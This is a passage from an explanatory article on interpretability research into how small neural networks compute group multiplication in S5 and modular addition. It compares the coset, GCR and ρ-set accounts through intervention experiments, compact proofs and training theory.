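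The paper distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality means all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality means these networks share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways.

The team trained both simple feedforward networks and transformers on seven groups: two cyclic groups, two dihedral groups (the symmetries of regular polygons), S5, S6 and A5. It concluded that every network used GCR, which supports weak universality, but the irreps differed between networks, which counts against strong universality. Across 50 feedforward networks trained on S5 from different random seeds, the sign and standard irreps were most common. The other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most of the networks learned two irreps,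 but some learned more.

Simplicity did not predict the choice very well. The team had expected networks to stop at four dimensions, because a four-dimensional irrep of S5 is already faithful, yet five-dimensional irreps were common. Networks also preferred the standard irrep to the other four-dimensional one, which gives better performance for the same total size of weights. (The ρ-set account of Wu and colleagues offers an explanation.)

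The case for weak universality rests on the claim that all the networks use GCR. If they don't, they may still share a principle based on coset tests instead. Neither version of Stander's paper discusses the universality hypothesis, so this is an inference from its results. Those results are consistent with weak universality, because almost every neuron in every network follows a coset pattern, while the mixture of subgroups changes from run to run.

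How much the networks vary depends on whether one compares their irreps or their subgroups. Stander and colleagues give the example of D10, a ten-element subgroup of S5 that corresponds to the symmetries of a pentagon. The function that is 1 on D10 and 0 elsewhere gets 45.5% of its variance from each of the two five-dimensional irreps and the rest from the sign irrep. A neuron could use either five-dimensional irrep alone and still be constant on every coset of D10. Two networks that used different five-dimensional irreps would therefore have different circuits when compared by irrep, but both would sort permutations by the same cosets.

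Conversely, two networks might both use the standard irrep while one tracks single objects and the other tracks pairs. The results from the 50 seeds therefore can't show whether the networks would vary more or less if someone counted subgroups.

### Approximate cosets

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that two circuits previously described for modular addition are versions of one procedure based on approximate cosets. Both circuits place the inputs on a circle, but the "clock" adds their angles while the "pizza" averages their positions. This difference had seemed to be more evidence against universality.

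A neuron's response to a number a might be a wave of frequency 11. In addition modulo 66, this wave repeats every six steps, so it has the same value at every multiple of 6, and these numbers form an exact coset. Because 67 is prime, addition modulo 67 has no exact cosets of this kind, but the wave's values at 0, 6 and 12 are still close. An approximate coset is a set of evenly spaced numbers like these, here six apart, to which the neuron responds similarly. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and combining several groupings identifies the correct sum. The paper argues that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

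To test this, the researchers trained feedforward networks and both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers, under many training settings. When they replaced the first-layer neurons with fitted waves, the networks kept perfect accuracy over a large range of settings. Later layers of the transformers also needed waves in the sum a + b.

This is good evidence that one description fits many designs, but it does not favour cosets over irreps. The proof that neurons fire on approximate cosets assumes that the neurons respond in waves, and the paper acknowledges that any such wave meets the definition. The irreps of a cyclic group also provide these waves. The paper conjectures that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets, but it tests only cyclic groups and relies on Stander and colleagues for permutations.

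Dihedral groups lie between those cases, since the order of multiplication matters in them but they have a large cyclic subgroup. McCracken, Wei and colleagues found in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication* that pre-activations in feedforward networks trained on these groups also concentrate on exact and approximate cosets. This extends the conjecture to a family of groups on which Chughtai and colleagues had reported GCR.

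### Computing the subspace before training

Irreps have remained central to work on these networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines whether a network that learns to multiply in an arbitrary finite group also learns the group's irreps. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used irreps to predict, before training, where a network's embeddings would end up.

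Jeong and colleagues followed the training setup of Stander and colleagues. Each coordinate of an embedding assigns one number to each of the 120 permutations in S5, so it is a vector in a 120-dimensional space. An irrep of dimension d corresponds to a subspace of d² dimensions. Jeong and colleagues argue that a network needs the complete subspace of a faithful irrep, or of a set of irreps that is jointly faithful. On S5, the smallest such subspaces belong to the two four-dimensional irreps and have 16 dimensions each. Anyone can compute these subspaces from the group's multiplication table alone.

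The team then trained 20 networks without intervening. A random embedding has about 13% of its squared size in either subspace. In all 20 networks, training concentrated the embedding in the subspace of the standard irrep, which the circuit for single objects uses, and the median network ended with 90.5% there. This is closer to strong universality than the varied irreps in the earlier study. But the networks were far from identical, since eight ended with only 33% to 58% of their embedding in that subspace and still generalised fully. This outcome was easy to reverse. When the team started ten networks with 18% of the embedding in the other four-dimensional irrep's subspace, all ten ended up there instead.

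The predicted subspace clearly matters to how quickly these networks generalise and to whether they can. Confining the embeddings to it cut the median time to generalisation from 64,050 steps to 150. Starting the embeddings closer to a random subspace of the same size gave no such speed-up. When the team removed every faithful irrep from the embeddings, the networks answered only 149 of the 8,640 test pairs correctly.

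In one control, networks restricted to what Jeong and colleagues call the coset basis never generalised. This doesn't count against Stander's account, because they class that basis as only part of an irrep's subspace. With the full coset construction, which contains the whole subspace, the networks learned as quickly as with the predicted subspace. The patterns for the 25 cosets and the entries of the standard irrep's matrices span the same 16 dimensions, so the experiment can show that a network needs that space, but not which of the two mechanisms it uses there.

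## What it takes to show that an account is right

Stander and colleagues argue that a proposed mechanism is only a theory until researchers have tested it thoroughly. They learned this from their own project. They could not tell what the network was doing from the patterns they first saw in its neurons, and Chughtai's team had inferred a different algorithm from much the same facts.

Stander's team points out that the evidence for a circuit inside a larger network is usually observational. A researcher sees that the circuit's activity correlates with some task on the inputs examined, but more than one theory can fit that observation. Even testing every input doesn't remove the problem, since both teams could run all 14,400 pairs in S5 and still reached different accounts. Stander's team therefore tried to break the circuit in targeted ways, and became confident in the coset account only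 when the damage matched its predictions.

### Interventions on the S5 networks

The team averaged the results of each intervention over 128 networks trained on S5. The table shows these averages alongside the results Wu and colleagues later got for addition modulo 53.

| Change to the network | S5 accuracy | S5 loss | Modulo 53 accuracy | Modulo 53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
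| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the sign of the right embedding | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 0, spread 0.1 | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.51% | 0.0752 |
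| Add noise with mean 0, spread 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| Add noise with mean 1, spread 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1, spread 1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The swap was meant to show that the two embeddings hold different information, right cosets for the left permutation and left cosets for the right one. After the swap, the S5 networks did no better than chance, or one in 120.

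The sign reversals test the cancellation that the account depends on. If the two halves of a pre-activation sum to zero when the product lies in the coset, they still do after both change sign, but not after only one does. Reversing only one sign lowers accuracy below chance, and the example neuron that tests whether the product sends 5 to 1 shows why. Together with its partner, it normally outputs 2|k − j|, which is zero for products in the coset. With the left sign reversed, the pair outputs 2|j + k − 6|, which averages 4.8 for products in the coset and 2.8 for the rest, so the pair now counts against the right answer.

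The noise tests concern the threshold at zero. An upward shift makes neurons fire when they should be silent, which wrongly penalises the coset that contains the answer, whereas a downward shift does not make silent neurons fire. As the team expected, noise with mean 1 did more harm than noise with mean −1.

The most striking test replaced the network's activation function with absolute value, which lets one neuron do what otherwise takes a neuron and its partner. The loss fell by a factor of about five million, although the paper's text wrongly describes the new loss as half the old one. Stander's team counted this result against GCR, which gives no reason to expect it.

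### The same results modulo 53

Because 53 is prime, addition modulo 53 has no useful cosets to test for. Yet when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained on this task, they found the same pattern throughout. The sizes differ, partly because they trained their networks for fewer steps.

Some of the tests are easy to pass. For example, swapping the embeddings ruins a network's performance even when the order of the inputs doesn't affect the answer, because each half of the weight matrix has adapted to its own embedding.

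The success of absolute value has a general explanation too. Any ReLU can be split into two parts:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

In both kinds of network, the x/2 parts cancel when the unembedding adds up the neurons. For S5, this follows from the symmetry of the ρ-set circuit described below. For modular addition, the neurons' input waves start at different points around the circle, and each output wave is shifted by twice as much as its inputs, so the x/2 parts average to zero. This leaves only |x|/2, so replacing the ReLU with |x| roughly doubles every score, which lowers the loss of a network that is already nearly always right.

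The S5 figures fit this explanation. When a network is confident and correct, doubling its scores squares each wrong answer's contribution to the loss. If one wrong answer made up the whole loss of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶, the new loss would be about 3.9 × 10⁻¹². If all 119 contributed equally, it would be about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The reported value lies between these two. This is only a rough check, because the reported losses are averages. The same cancellation also explains why reversing both signs does not harm performance, since |−x| = |x|. Two successes that seem separate therefore come from one property, which networks without exact cosets also have.

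A defender of cosets could reply that networks for addition modulo 53 use the approximate cosets that *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes. If so, the matching results are less surprising. But the defender would be giving up the specific claim that Stander's team wanted to confirm, that the neurons follow exact subgroups, because the interventions can't distinguish exact cosets from approximate ones.

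Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. A successful test supports a theory less if rival theories predict the same result. Zhang and Li's coset swap on recurrent networks for A5 was a more demanding test than Stander's interventions. The networks were tracking which of 20 cosets contained the running product. When Zhang and Li copied the few directions that encode the coset from a donor run into another run, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions over the next 50 inputs followed the donor's coset. When they copied everything except those directions, 89.1% to 99.9% of predictions kept the original coset. The swap tests a prediction about which wrong answer the network should give, whereas Stander's interventions mostly test predictions about whether performance will rise or fall.

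### The ρ-set account

Wu and colleagues also offer their own explanation of the S5 networks, based on ρ-sets. A ρ-set is a set of vectors that an irrep ρ permutes among themselves, even though it acts on the whole space. For example, the triangle irrep of S3 rotates and reflects the plane, but it only permutes the triangle's three corners.

For the standard irrep of S5, one such set consists of the five coordinate vectors in five-dimensional space with their average subtracted from each. The resulting vectors, b₁ to b₅, sum to zero and are evenly spaced in a four-dimensional space. A permutation that sends object i to object j sends bᵢ to bⱼ.

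Each neuron in the circuit uses two of these vectors, bᵢ and bₘ, and all the neurons share one further vector, a. For inputs g and h and a candidate answer z, the weights are:

- left value: bᵢ · ρ(g)a
- right value: −a · ρ(h)bₘ
- unembedding weight: −bᵢ · ρ(z)bₘ

Suppose g sends j to i, and h sends m to k. The left value is then a · bⱼ and the right value is −a · bₖ. They cancel if j = k, which is when the product sends m to i. This is Stander's coset test. With i = 1, m = 5 and a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the formulas give exactly the values of the example neuron.

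They also give the unembedding weight, which the coset account leaves open. It is −0.8 for candidates that send m to i and 0.2 for all others. There are 25 pairs of vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, and their contributions add up to a simple score:

score of z = C − ½ Σ |a · bₜ₍ₖ₎ − a · bₖ|,

where t = g⁻¹zh⁻¹, the sum runs over the five objects k, and C is the same for every candidate. If z is the correct answer, t is the identity and the sum is zero. Any other candidate loses points, provided that a gives the five objects different values. With the values above, the correct answer scores 8 and no other candidate scores more than 6. For the inputs g = 25413 and h = 31524, the correct product 42351 scores 8, while 42315 scores 4.

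This circuit has only one neuron per coset. Each neuron still misses half of the combinations outside its coset, but the linear parts cancel across all 25 neurons, so together they act as if each computed an absolute value. Stander's team had explained how extra neurons for the same coset could recover the missing information. The ρ-set account shows that a complete set of neurons for different cosets can also recover it.

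The ρ-set account also explains why neurons concentrate on a single irrep, which the coset account could not. The left value depends only on where g⁻¹ sends bᵢ, so it is constant on cosets of the subgroup that leaves bᵢ in place. It also uses only one irrep, because it is built from entries of ρ(g). Wu and colleagues prove the converse, that any function with both properties comes from a ρ-set. Neither property is enough alone. For example, the standard character uses one irrep, but it has a unique peak at the identity, so it is not constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element.

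The account supplies the multiplication step missing from GCR. Under GCR, a neuron's left half can be any mixture of the 16 entries of ρ(g). Wu and colleagues found that the matrix of mixing coefficients has rank one, so two vectors determine it, and that the left and right halves share one of those vectors. This lets the network compare two positions in the ρ-set without calculating the product matrix.

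The size of the ρ-set also predicts which irreps networks learn most often. S5 has a second four-dimensional irrep, which is the standard one multiplied by the sign. In this irrep, odd permutations reverse the vectors as well as permuting them, so the smallest ρ-set contains both bᵢ and −bᵢ for each object. It therefore has ten vectors and needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard irrep. The five-dimensional irrep associated with F20 needs only six vectors, one per coset, and 36 neurons. In the 50 networks that Chughtai's team trained, the ranking of irreps by how often they were learned matched the size of the smallest ρ-set, not the dimension of the irrep.

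Similar geometry appears in other networks. Wu and colleagues extracted the corners of an icosahedron from the weights of a feedforward network trained on A5. In four of the six recurrent networks that Zhang and Li studied on the same group, the average internal states for the 20 cosets lay close to the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each input rotated them. Those 20 points are a ρ-set for a three-dimensional irrep of A5. Zhang and Li's task and architecture differ from Stander's, however.

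### Compact proofs

To test explanations more strictly, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about accuracy. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and return a percentage of inputs on which the network is guaranteed to be right. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a high guarantee with less computation.

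The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates how far the correct answer's score exceeds every other answer's in that network, then calculates the most the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also answer correctly. The first calculation takes little compute under the ρ-set account, because the score depends only on g⁻¹zh⁻¹. Every input pair therefore produces the same 120 scores in a different order, so checking one pair is enough.

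Of 100 networks trained on S5, the ρ-set account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45, and almost all of the others got a guarantee of 0%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, and the team could not get a useful guarantee from GCR either.

Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of these networks. In 45 of the 100, they found a specific departure from their account. Some networks did not use the same vector a in every neuron, and these tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. All the networks they examined showed both the coset pattern and the irrep pattern, so finding those patterns is not enough to explain how a network computes its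 answers.

The team acknowledges that a failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation. Someone has to translate an informal account into a program, which must assume the worst wherever the account leaves something open. The coset program had to do so for many of the weights. The team also found a large bias term in the unembedding that Stander's description does not mention. They trained networks without one to give the coset account a fairer test, but still got no useful guarantee.

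For the standard irrep, the ρ-set score can be written entirely in terms of where each object goes. A coset account that specified the same weights would have the same guarantee. The proofs therefore show that Stander's published account is incomplete, but cosets may still be a valid way to describe the circuit.

### What the theory of training adds

Two theoretical papers from 2026 are about why training produces these patterns. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, in a simplified model of training, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irrep (or an irrep and its complex conjugate). It also proves that, in this model, the matrices describing the neuron's weights have rank one and the output matrix is proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had observed the same relations in trained networks.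 The proof supports the half of their account about irreps and offers a reason for the concentration that Stander's team could not explain.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, study networks that multiply two or more group elements. They show that networks with very small initial weights learn one irrep at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group. They also call their rank-one solutions essentially equivalent to those in Wu's work. That overstates the similarity, because a rank-one matrix can use any vector, and S5 sends a typical vector in the standard irrep's space to 120 different vectors. Cosets appear only if the vector belongs to a smaller set, such as the five above. Neither paper proves that training selects such vectors.

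Both proofs also replace the ReLU with a polynomial, which for two inputs is a square. Because (x + y)² contains the term 2xy, a squaring neuron can multiply a number from the left input by one from the right. GCR needs this operation, and a single ReLU does not perform it. Marchetti and colleagues found similar learning curves with ReLU on cyclic groups, but the theorems don't establish how Stander's networks compute.

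The papers differ on which irreps networks tend to learn. Marchetti and colleagues predict a bias towards low-dimensional irreps, which is slight for two inputs and grows with longer sequences. The other paper finds higher-dimensional irreps more often in its S4 experiments, because they start with a larger share of the random weights. Neither rule explains why networks trained on S5 learn one four-dimensional irrep more often than the other, but the number of neurons in a ρ-set circuit can explain it. Marchetti and colleagues also train on every input pair, so their account doesn't explain grokking.

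### Larger models

Stander and colleagues found the work difficult and the circuits surprising, even though the network was small and the mathematical group was thoroughly studied. They expect real models to be harder to interpret, and warn that "mistakenly trusting illusory interpretability techniques could be disastrous".

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind has since scaled back the goal of complete explanation, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to work aimed more directly at safety problems.
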